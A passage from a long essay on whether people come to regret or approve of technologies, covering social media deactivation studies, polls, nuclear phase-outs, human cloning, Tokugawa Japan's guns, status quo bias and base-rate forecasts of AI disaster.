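The trap would probably be hard to escape even if everyone agreed to leave. TikTok users would still have wanted $39 to stay away when most of the others had gone, so each would have been tempted back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may like being among the few who still see the latest trends. Countries that had agreed to give up nuclear weapons would be similarly tempted to rearm.

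The result for Instagram is much weaker. Fewer than half of its users would have paid for everyone to leave, and the median user would have wanted about $10 to accept it. The answers varied so widely that the true average could be anywhere from about −$20 to $7. For TikTok, the corresponding range is about −$34 to −$14, so the average is clearly negative.

### What the map apps reveal

Map apps were meant as a check on the method. If the questions led students to reject whatever they were asked about, the average value of map apps would have been negative too, and it wasn't. But that value was $32 lower if everyone left than if a student left alone, and a quarter of users would have paid to be rid of the apps. Only 5% of map users said they wanted to live in a world without them, so it isn't clear why so many would pay.

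Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students dislike big technology companies or other people being on their phones. Either dislike would also lower the value of TikTok. If we treat the whole $32 as a distortion and add it back, the average value of TikTok existing rises to about $8 and that of Instagram to about $26, so neither app is a trap for its average user.

That correction is probably too harsh. Being tired of other people staring at phones is a real harm, and map apps may also harm non-users, for instance by sending traffic down quiet streets. Even so, the comparison makes the negative averages less certain than they look. The finding that the value falls much further for social media is more robust. The fall was $21 larger for Instagram than for map apps, and $47 larger for TikTok.

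### Who took part, and what they were choosing

Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are happy with an app are less likely to volunteer to leave it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked everyone in the Instagram survey, including those who refused, whether they would prefer a world without Instagram. Of those who agreed to take part, 57% said they would, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so the volunteers were more hostile to Instagram than the whole group, but only by about 10 percentage points. The volunteers were also mostly women, about 21 years old on average, and on their summer break.

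People can want everyone to take a four-week break from an app without wanting the app gone. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to take the break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok when asked directly. Even users who preferred a world with TikTok would have paid $15 on average for the break. For Instagram the difference ran the other way, with 57% preferring a world without it and 46% willing to pay for the break. A fair reading is that between a third and three-fifths of these TikTok users, and about half of these Instagram users, would rather be without the app if everyone else were too.

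The mass deactivation was also never likely to happen. The researchers said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but on average only 7% of undergraduates at these universities belonged to the panel they recruited from. No mass deactivation took place, and they admit that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". The trial registration (Bursztyn, 2025) described the surveys as "hypothetical-valuation", and only individual deactivations went to a lottery.

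It matters for the answers whether the students believed the mass deactivation would happen. In the Instagram survey, they put its chance at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely than the typical student did would have paid $19 for it, while the more doubtful students wanted to be paid $4 to take part. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the results would have been more negative if the students had found the deactivation more credible. But students who strongly wanted the deactivation may have been more willing to believe in it.

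Some of the team have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, as they disclose in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). This gives them a stake in the answer, though they also published most of the figures that weaken their case.

### Why people don't just leave

Tyler Cowen, whose argument from the printing press appears above, interviewed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media* (2024). Cowen asked why young people don't find ways to spend less time on screens if screens make them so miserable. Haidt replied that his students at New York University say they can't quit because everyone else is on the apps, and he cited Bursztyn's experiment.

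Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without their app why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76% mentioned the fear of missing out. Among TikTok users, 40% mentioned it, 33% mentioned addiction and 31% mentioned entertainment. So Haidt's reply fits Instagram better than TikTok. It also explains why people keep an account better than why they spend five hours a day on it, since ten minutes would be enough to keep up with their friends. Cowen's question is therefore still worth asking about the hours, and addiction is probably a better answer than the fear of missing out.

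People may also be wrong about what leaving would feel like. When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without Instagram how they would feel if only they left, 38% expected to miss out, but 35% said they wouldn't mind much and 18% expected to benefit. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) describes a much larger experiment. Researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid more than a quarter of them to leave for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Those who left Instagram scored about 0.04 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up by less than two places.

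This is evidence against the idea of a trap, since these people left while nearly everyone they knew stayed, and on average they felt no worse. If the students' fear of leaving is exaggerated, many of them could leave now and be fine. But the researchers measured mood, and people can miss hearing about social events without their mood getting worse.

### The Harris Poll and cheap answers

In 2024 Haidt and Will Johnson, chief executive of the polling company Harris, asked 1,006 American adults aged 18 to 27 which products they wished nobody had invented. They describe the results in The Salt Lake Tribune's *What does Gen Z really think about social media?*

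| Platform | Year of launch | Share who wished it "was never invented" |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2004 | 37% |
| YouTube | 2005 | 15% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 2006 | 50% |
| Instagram | 2010 | 34% |
| Snapchat | 2011 | 43% |
| TikTok | 2017 | 47% |

Only 21% said the same of the smartphone and 17% of the internet. Haidt and Johnson compare the regret about social media with that of smokers, 71% of whom said in a 2014 survey that they regretted starting. The comparison isn't exact, because smokers regret their own choice, whereas a student who wishes TikTok didn't exist may think she was right to join once her friends had.

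The poll is easier to criticise than the experiment. Respondents gave up nothing by wishing that X did not exist, and nobody asked them what would have taken its place. The percentages also include people who have never used the platform in question, so they don't measure users' regret. Of the same respondents, 52% said social media had benefited their own lives and 29% said it had hurt them.

Survey answers can still be informative when respondents have nothing at stake. The respondents were harder on X than on YouTube, which they presumably would not have been if they were only venting. In Bursztyn and colleagues' data, Instagram users who said they preferred a world without it would have paid an average of $21 to have everyone leave, while those who preferred a world with it wanted $13 to accept everyone leaving.

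In 2023, the discussion site Reddit introduced charges that shut down several independent apps people used to read it. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), about 45% of the apps' users who had publicly threatened to leave Reddit did so, compared with 22% of the apps' users overall. Most people who threatened to leave therefore stayed, but they were still about twice as likely to leave as the apps' users in general.

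### What use shows about approval

Using an app shows that a person would rather be on it than be without it while others have it, but not that she approves of it. Heavier use doesn't necessarily show approval either. Students who used TikTok every day wanted $23 more to quit while others stayed than less frequent users did, and daily Instagram users wanted $14 more. But daily users did not place a significantly higher value on either app existing for everyone.

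The same gap could exist for older inventions. As more people bought cars, shops and jobs moved to places that were hard to reach without one, so a family could need a car and still have been better off in a town built for walking. People who say that hardly anyone would give up an invention usually have in mind surplus given others' use, but they need surplus against non-existence to show that hardly anyone would choose a world without it. Both are surely enormous for electricity, but it is harder to be sure for cars or mobile phones.

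Individual choices can also understate a technology's benefits. A vaccine protects people who don't take it, so what each person would pay for her own dose understates how much she benefits from the vaccine's existence. Defenders of past inventions can fairly point out that looking only at individual choices leaves out some of their best examples.

Companies can also gain users by making life worse for non-users. In their policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. Richard Holden and two colleagues at the University of New South Wales have modelled how such a network grows, as Donaldson explains. A few people who enjoy the attention join first. Others who dislike the network then follow because staying away has become worse than joining, and each new member adds to the pressure on those who remain outside.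 In this model, a network that harms its users can grow without addicting anyone, and its usage figures would look just like those of a network people were glad to have.

Removing the apps would be a loss to many users, however. In the experiment, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users would not have paid for everyone to leave, and some wanted $200 or more in compensation if everyone did.

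### Whether regret fades

Perhaps people always resent a new technology at first and later come to accept it. In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 American adults about the effects of several technologies. The table shows the percentages who called the effects positive and negative (YouGov, *Technology and Its Effects*, 2026).

| Technology | Own life: positive | Own life: negative | Society: positive | Society: negative |
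|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 72% | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| Internet | 72% | 8% | 66% | 16% |
| Smartphones | 65% | 13% | 61% | 21% |
| Television | 55% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| Social media | 35% | 30% | 26% | 53% |

In the survey, slightly more people thought social media had been good for them than bad, but twice as many thought it had been bad for society as thought it had been good. This could be because each user gains from being on it but everyone loses from everyone being on it. It could also be because people think others are more easily harmed than themselves, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

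Television came into everyday use before anything else in the table, and people judge it fairly mildly. In 1961 the head of the American broadcasting regulator called it a "vast wasteland", but only 15% now think it has been bad for society, so regret may well have faded. Age doesn't explain much of the other results, though. Facebook is older than the iPhone, yet people are far harder on social media than on smartphones. In the Harris Poll, the platforms people regretted most and least, X and YouTube, launched within about a year of each other. Regret can also grow, as it did for the atomic bomb.

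A person's age may matter more. In the YouGov survey, 41% of adults under 30 said social media had been bad for society, compared with 54% to 57% in the older age groups. People over 30 are more likely to remember adult life before these apps became almost universal, and so to be able to compare the two. But about three in ten people in every age group said social media had been bad for them personally.

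If people under 30 keep their present views, regret about social media will fade as older generations die. Approval would then come mostly from people who had never known anything else, as approval of farming does now. But today's young adults may become more critical as they get older or watch their own children use the apps. In the Harris Poll, 45% of them said they would not let their child have a smartphone before high school.

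## Nuclear power, human cloning and Japan's guns: technologies held back

Every invention described so far went into wide use, even those that people later withdrew. Societies have also held inventions back by never starting to use them, by stopping, or by using them less. The argument from past technologies leaves these decisions out, because it rests only on whether people would undo inventions that went ahead. If people also come to approve of holding inventions back, their approval of electricity or railways is weaker evidence for going ahead than it seems.

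### The American slowdown

In the early 1970s, American officials expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and they ordered none for about thirty years after 1978. Fletcher (2026), in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, puts the number now operating at 94.

Orders for new reactors in the United States had already dried up before March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though many people date the slowdown to that accident. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly since the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates had risen, and reactors took longer to build and cost more, partly because regulators kept adding safety requirements. So nobody in Washington ever decided that the country should do without new reactors.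 Utilities could stop ordering them because coal, and later gas, could supply the electricity instead. Regulators could enforce their rules because power reactors are far too big to build in secret.

In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Peter Lang estimated the effects of the worldwide slowdown in nuclear construction by assuming that the falling prices and rapid building of the 1960s had continued until 2015. On that assumption, the world would have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths, and reactors would cost about a tenth of what they do. This is a generous upper limit on the losses. Construction costs also rose in France, whose government strongly supported nuclear power, so American regulation and public fear can't fully explain the increase.

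The rest of the American economy kept growing after reactor construction slowed, and output per person roughly doubled between 1978 and 2023. This suggests that a country can hold back one industry without holding back everything else. The slowdown may still have been a bad decision, since with more reactors output might have grown faster and the air would have been cleaner.

### Germany closes working reactors

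Germany went further and shut reactors that were running well. Protesters had opposed new plants there since the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision within months, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last ones in 2023.

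Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated the cost of the first closures. They used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, and most of that was the value of lives lost to air pollution.

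People often quote higher figures. In a working paper, Jarvis and colleagues (2020) had put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) repeated their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Those totals imply a value of nearly $8 million per death, so the cost in money depends a good deal on the value chosen.

Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident, and a rough calculation shows how much that was worth. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two disasters on the largest scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is one per 10,000 reactor-years. Ten German reactors, the number closed by 2017, would then have such a disaster about once in 1,000 years. If it cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government expects to spend on Fukushima, the expected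 cost would be

€200 billion ÷ 1,000 = €0.2 billion a year.

That is a fifteenth of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. Even if a disaster were ten times as expensive, the figure would still be below that estimate. Someone could still prefer a steady loss to a small risk of catastrophe, or reasonably doubt that two accidents are enough to estimate a rate. But they can't defend the closures by saying that coal was safer on average.

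### Deaths that nuclear power prevented

Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, tried to count the deaths that nuclear power had prevented around the world from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would have replaced all of it, about 95% coal and 5% gas. They then multiplied the electricity by the number of deaths that each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is roughly what 300,000 German homes use in a year. The European figures they used were 28.67 deaths for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power, including accidents and pollution. So each TWh of nuclear electricity prevented about

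0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.074 ≈ 27 deaths.

Their total was 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. In Germany alone, nuclear power had prevented about 117,000 deaths.

The coal figure could be four times too high or too low, so the German total could be anywhere from 29,000 to 470,000. The assumption that coal would have replaced nuclear power matters even more. If gas had replaced all the nuclear electricity, the world total would fall to about 185,000. As with Fogel's railways, the value of the invention depends mostly on the next best option. Kharecha and Hansen think coal was the more likely substitute because coal plants resemble nuclear plants in size, running hours and cost. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper, and Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they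 had never assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

Supporters of Germany's nuclear exit can point out that wind and solar power grew very quickly after 2011. Kharecha and Sato (2019) agree in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* that this growth kept emissions from rising much, but they argue that Germany and Japan could have avoided many deaths by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power. This seems the right comparison, because Germany could have built the same wind turbines and closed coal plants before nuclear ones.

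After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel. Electricity became more expensive, and people used less of it. Dalton (2019), in *Nuclear Shutdown Led To More Deaths Than Accident, Says Report*, describes a study that found that the resulting deaths, many of them in very cold weather, significantly outnumbered those from the accident itself.

### The argument about cost

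The best argument against nuclear power today is that it costs too much. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. In DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), the German environment minister, Carsten Schneider, argues that a risky technology that still needs state support after 75 years should give way to better alternatives. The head of RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, says private companies can't sensibly invest in small reactors because no supplier will commit to a fixed price and construction time.

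This is a good argument against building many new plants, at least until someone builds them more cheaply, but it doesn't justify closing old ones. By 2011 Germans had already paid for their reactors, and Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of running them at only about $10 per megawatt-hour, less than for fossil fuel plants. Germany's exit therefore looks like a mistake even if the American slowdown was sensible.

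### Governments change their minds

Several governments have recently reversed their policies against nuclear power. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that parliament backed lifting the ban on new plants in June, nine years after Swiss voters approved the ban. Italy closed its last reactors after a 1987 referendum, and its Senate gave final approval in September to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power, according to the Associated Press' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Taiwan shut its last working reactor in 2025, and in November 2026 a majority of voters voted to abandon the policy that had closed it, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). The American regulator has approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, in Tennessee.

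Even the Green party of England and Wales dropped its blanket opposition to nuclear power in October. The energy researcher Andrew Stirling, quoted in nuclear-news' *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026), called the change "completely irrational" and said history had broadly vindicated the party's concerns.

Germany has not reversed its exit from nuclear power, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it "a serious strategic mistake" (Nuclear Engineering International, *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*). He said in March 2026 that it was too late to go back. The difficulty is partly political, since he would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which he refuses to work. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power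 plants*, 2026).

German opinion on the exit from nuclear power has turned too. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported it. By March 2026, 40% called it right and 53% called it wrong, according to SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), a survey of 1,944 people. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but a drop that large is probably real.

Some of this regret depends on hindsight. In 2011 few people expected Russia to invade Ukraine and cut off most of Germany's gas. But it was well known that coal smoke kills people, so the officials who closed the reactors could have foreseen the largest harm, the deaths from burning more coal.

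### Human cloning

Few people regret the decision not to clone human beings. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and placed the resulting embryo in a ewe. The same method might produce a child with the genes of a living person.

Within days of the announcement in early 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but many countries voted against the declaration because it also seemed to condemn cloning embryos for research. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a child, although its drug regulator claims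 the power to stop it and some states forbid it.

The refusal to clone humans has lasted nearly thirty years. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced any evidence. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said he had placed cloned embryos in four women, without a successful pregnancy.

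The bans on human cloning have probably held because few people have strong reasons to break them. Infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm, and a country that cloned people would gain nothing over its rivals in trade or war. Cloning also rarely succeeds. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In work published in 2018, Chinese scientists transferred 79 macaque embryos cloned from fetal cells into 21 females and got two healthy babies.

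Rules alone might not have been enough. Most scientists also opposed editing the genes of human embryos that would become children, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison. The difference may be that gene editing had become fairly easy.

The case for allowing cloning is stronger than cloning's unpopularity suggests. In 1997 Francis Crick, Richard Dawkins and others signed a declaration, published by the International Academy of Humanism, warning against "a Luddite rejection of cloning". They pointed out that religious critics had also opposed anaesthesia and artificial insemination, both of which had done enormous good. This is an argument from past technologies, but they chose examples that had worked out. The philosopher John Harris argued more directly that being genetically the same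 as someone else can't be what makes cloning wrong, because identical twins already share their genes and nobody thinks this violates their dignity.

Another objection is that cloning would harm the child, but as with farming, the non-identity problem makes this hard to show unless her life would not be worth living.

The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's disgust at cloning contained wisdom. But he had also objected to IVF in the early 1970s, and more than ten million people have since been born through it. One of his worries in both cases was that the procedure couldn't be ethically tested on children, who can't consent, but this worry turned out to be exaggerated for IVF.

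Before the first IVF baby was born, though, rabbits and mice conceived by IVF had mostly looked normal, whereas most cloned animals die before or soon after birth, and some survivors have serious defects. Someone who judged both procedures on the evidence of the time could have supported IVF and opposed cloning. If cloning became as safe as IVF, opponents would need other reasons, such as the pressure on a child who grows up as a copy of someone her parents admire.

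Only about one in ten Americans tells Gallup that cloning humans is morally acceptable. This is weaker evidence against cloning than it looks, because no cloned people exist to disagree. If doctors had started cloning people in 1997, some clones would now be in their twenties, and few people would tell them they should not have been born.

### Japan's guns

*Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by the American essayist Noel Perrin, describes how Japan mastered guns and then turned away from them. Portuguese travellers brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and warlords used them by the thousand in civil wars over the following decades. Perrin thought that by the end of the century Japan probably had more guns than any other country. Then the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordered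 fewer and fewer guns. Warriors went back to the sword. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's weapons were about two centuries out of date.

Perrin argued that the warriors had good reasons for giving up guns. A farmer with a gun could kill a trained swordsman, swords had a symbolic value that guns lacked, and Japan, as an island country, was hard to invade. He wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people can choose which technologies to keep.

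Historians have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used to protect crops from boar and deer. Feudal lords also kept stocks of guns, and samurai went on studying gunnery. Japan fought no large war between the end of the Shimabara rebellion in 1638 and the nineteenth century, so demand for guns would have fallen even if nobody had objected to them. On this account, Japan kept its guns but stopped fighting wars, and its gunmakers stopped improving their designs because they had little reason to.

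Japan did show some restraint with guns, though less than in the legend. The shoguns controlled gunmaking, and peasants who owned guns for hunting rarely fired them at officials, even during protests. This restraint lasted about two centuries because a single government had defeated all its rivals and no foreign army was threatening to invade. Once foreign warships appeared, Japan bought modern weapons as fast as it could, and both sides used them in the civil war of 1868–69.

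No polls show whether the Japanese approved of the restrictions on guns. The shoguns gained most from the policy, since it kept their subjects weak. A farmer might have welcomed the long peace and still resented the government that enforced it.

### How people warm to a restriction

Opinion tends to shift in favour of whatever has just happened, including bans. The psychologist Kristin Laurin tested this in three field studies, published as *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) and summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

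In the first study, Laurin recruited people in San Francisco through Facebook advertisements and asked them about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after it took effect viewed it more favourably than those who answered on the Tuesday before. In the second study, she asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places such as parks and restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. After the law began, smokers lowered their estimates of how much they had been smoking in those places, as though the law had affected them less. Smokers who answered again just before the law began didn't change their estimates.

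The third study followed Americans before and just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. They became more positive about his presidency within three days, including those who had preferred another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Laurin registered the study's plan in advance, which makes it less likely that she picked out a lucky result.

People learn very little about a policy in a few days, so experience probably doesn't explain the change. Laurin thinks people make the best of what they feel stuck with. The evidence is limited, though, because the first study compared different groups of people, and the smokers reported their habits rather than their approval. The effect also seems to vary by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after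 the Supreme Court established them, but the court's decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave its centre during a trial from January to July 2006. About a third of residents supported the charge beforehand, but just over half of voters chose to keep it in a referendum that September, and about 70% of people supported it five years later. Traffic across the boundary had fallen by about a fifth, so many people may have changed their minds because the charge worked.

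Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, helps to separate the two explanations. It had less congestion to relieve when it introduced a similar charge in 2013, yet support rose there too. The transport economists Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton concluded that the main reason was status quo bias rather than better information. Even so, 57% of the city's voters rejected the charge in a 2014 referendum.

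Laboratory experiments show the same tendency in people who have nothing at stake. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported that people rate an arrangement more highly when they believe it is the existing one rather than an alternative. In a follow-up, *Longer Is Better* (2010), people viewed acupuncture more favourably the longer they were told it had existed, and liked the taste of a chocolate more if they thought it had been on sale since 1937 than if they thought it was recent.

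Austria may be an example on a national scale. It built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch it on. Today 76% of Austrians think their country is right to do without nuclear power, and only 12% want nuclear electricity, compared with 39% of Germans. But the Chernobyl accident, which hit Austria hard, happened between the vote and the poll, and Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so it gave up less than Germany did.

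Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test (2006) to check for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have either more or less of something should explain why the present amount is about right. An Austrian who would not open a nuclear plant could ask whether she would vote to close one that had run safely since 1978. If she wouldn't, she may simply be favouring what exists, or she may have a good reason, because building a plant and dismantling one are both expensive.

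### Regret in spite of the bias

The German poll is evidence that status quo bias can be overcome, since most Germans called the nuclear exit wrong after three years without nuclear power. Among people aged 70 and over, who remember decades of nuclear electricity as well as Chernobyl, 60% call it wrong, compared with 38% of those under 30. Opinion differs even more by party, with 90% of AfD voters and only 13% of Green voters calling the exit wrong.

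People also miss things that new technology replaced. In August 2026 YouGov asked 2,144 Americans about 41 technologies, showing each person a random 20. Among former users of vinyl record players, 42% said they missed them and wanted to use them again. The figure was 36% for digital cameras, 29% for CD players and 4% for dial-up internet. Among former dial-up users, 81% were glad to be rid of it.

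The wide range suggests that people judge old technologies at least partly on their merits. If they simply approved of whatever they had now, nobody would want a record player back, and if they were merely nostalgic, more of them would want dial-up back. The range also weakens the idea that nobody looks back. But people can want a record player back without wishing that nobody had invented the CD or streaming. Their wish can't be very strong, since shops still sell record players and most of the 42% could buy one tomorrow.

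### Four combinations

People can adopt or refuse an invention, and they can later approve of the decision or regret it. The next table gives an example of each combination.

| | Most people approve | Most people regret it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Electricity | Nuclear weapons, whose invention 62% of Americans called a bad thing in 2015 |
| Refused or given up | Human cloning, which about one American in ten calls morally acceptable | Nuclear power in Germany, where 53% call the exit wrong |

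People who argue from past technologies draw nearly all their examples from inventions that were adopted and later approved of. To support going ahead, though, they need to compare how often people later approved of adopting an invention with how often they approved of refusing one. Suppose people later approved of 85 out of 100 decisions to adopt and 80 out of 100 decisions to refuse. Someone who looked only at the adoptions would think that a new invention had an excellent chance of approval, but the chance for refusing it would be only five percentage points lower.

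These numbers are invented, because nobody has a full list of refusals. People forget refusals even faster than they forget withdrawn products. Around 1960, for example, American physicists planned to dig a harbour in Alaska with hydrogen bombs. The government dropped the plan after local Inupiat people and some biologists objected, and hardly anyone now remembers it as a technology that society wisely turned down.

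A defender can reply that approval of refusing a technology is less trustworthy than approval of adopting one, because people who use electricity know what they get from it, while people who have never had a technology can't know what they are missing. This seems right, and it is the best reason to suspect that societies refuse too many technologies.

### Why lost gains are hard to see

People who die because a country burned more coal don't know it. Their death certificates list heart disease or lung cancer, and no doctor could tell which of them would have lived had the reactors stayed open. The people who left their homes near Fukushima could be identified, and they appeared on the evening news. In 1850 the economist Frédéric Bastiat drew the general distinction between the effects of a policy that people see and those they have to work out.

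People also tend to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent it but might kill some. Vaccinating would have saved lives at any risk below 10 in 10,000, but many refused unless the risk was much lower. A regulator can expect an inquiry after approving a dangerous product, but at most a complaint from the company after rejecting a useful one.

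But the harms we avoid by refusing a technology are just as hard to see. Nobody can point to the children who would have been born with defects if doctors had started cloning people in 1997. So the missing evidence wouldn't necessarily favour adoption.

Both kinds of effect become visible when one country goes ahead and another holds back. This may be why people regret the limits on nuclear power more than the ban on cloning. France has 57 reactors, and neighbouring Germany emits several times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. No country has cloned people, so nobody can see whether countries that ban it are missing anything.

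Comparing countries can also show that a refusal was right. In 1960 a drug company asked the American regulator to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe, and the company complained about the delay. Then doctors in Germany and Australia realised that the drug was causing severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children around the world. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. If no other country had sold thalidomide, Americans could not have known what harm she had prevented.

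## Artificial intelligence: applying the record to a new technology

People can judge nuclear power partly by comparing France with Germany, but no country has lived with advanced AI for decades while another did without it. Anyone judging how AI will turn out therefore has to forecast, and people who argue from past technologies base their forecasts on the record of earlier inventions. Calculating a probability from that record takes only a little arithmetic, but deciding which inventions to include is much harder.

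### Twenty technologies and no disaster

Suppose someone lists 20 disruptive technologies, none of which ended in disaster. The next one still could, because a run of 20 can easily be luck. If each technology had a one in 50 chance of disaster, all 20 would avoid it about two times in three.

The rule of succession, which gave 92% for a list of ten endorsed inventions, covers cases like this. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked it out in the eighteenth century, assumed that, before anyone has seen a single case, every possible rate of disaster from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 20 technologies in a row without a disaster is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so a clean record makes low rates much more believable than high ones. Averaging over all the rates, with each weighted by how well it fits the record, gives

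chance that the next is a disaster = ∫ *p*(1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* = (1/462) ÷ (1/21) = 1/22,

or about 4.5%, where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The rule works as though the list had two extra entries, one disaster and one success.

Other starting assumptions give other forecasts.

| Starting assumption | Chance of disaster before seeing the record | Chance after 20 technologies without one |
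|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 50% | 4.5% |
| Half an extra disaster and half an extra success | 50% | 2.4% |
| One extra disaster and 99 extra successes | 1% | 0.8% |
| Even odds that disaster is impossible; if it is possible, every rate is equally likely | 25% | 0.2% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of more than 20, although they all use the same record of 20 technologies. Optimists will prefer the forecast in the last row, but it assumes a fair chance that inventions can't cause a disaster at all, which has been harder to believe since the first nuclear weapons were built in 1945.

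### How bad a disaster would have to be

At 4.5%, there are 21 chances of a good outcome for every chance of a disaster. If *B* is the usual benefit and *D* the harm a disaster would do, going ahead breaks even when

(21/22) × *B* = (1/22) × *D*, so *D* = 21 × *B*.

Going ahead is therefore a bad bet if a disaster would be more than 21 times as bad as the usual benefit is good. With the other starting assumptions, the break-even figure rises to 41, 119 or 483. Two people can agree that a technology has a 95% chance of turning out well and still disagree about whether to build it, because one thinks a disaster would be far worse than the other does.

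This doesn't always favour caution. Suppose the disaster would kill everyone, and AI would otherwise make every future year of human life 10% better. The loss is then only ten times the gain, so going ahead beats never having AI. If AI would make life only 3% better, the loss is 33 times the gain, and going ahead is the worse choice. People who expect enormous gains can accept a sizeable risk of catastrophe without contradicting themselves, which may help to explain why some of the people building AI also warn about it. Many others, whom nobody has asked, would refuse to stake their families' lives at those odds for a 10% improvement.

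### Which record to use

In 1866 the logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics could be true, but a doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the base rates alone don't determine which class to use. Venn's doctor could look for records of English people with tuberculosis, but there are no records of earlier inventions just like AI.

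In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Arvind Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, Klein begins by asking whether AI is a new species, so that historical comparisons don't hold, or close enough to past revolutionary technologies to come with a "road map".

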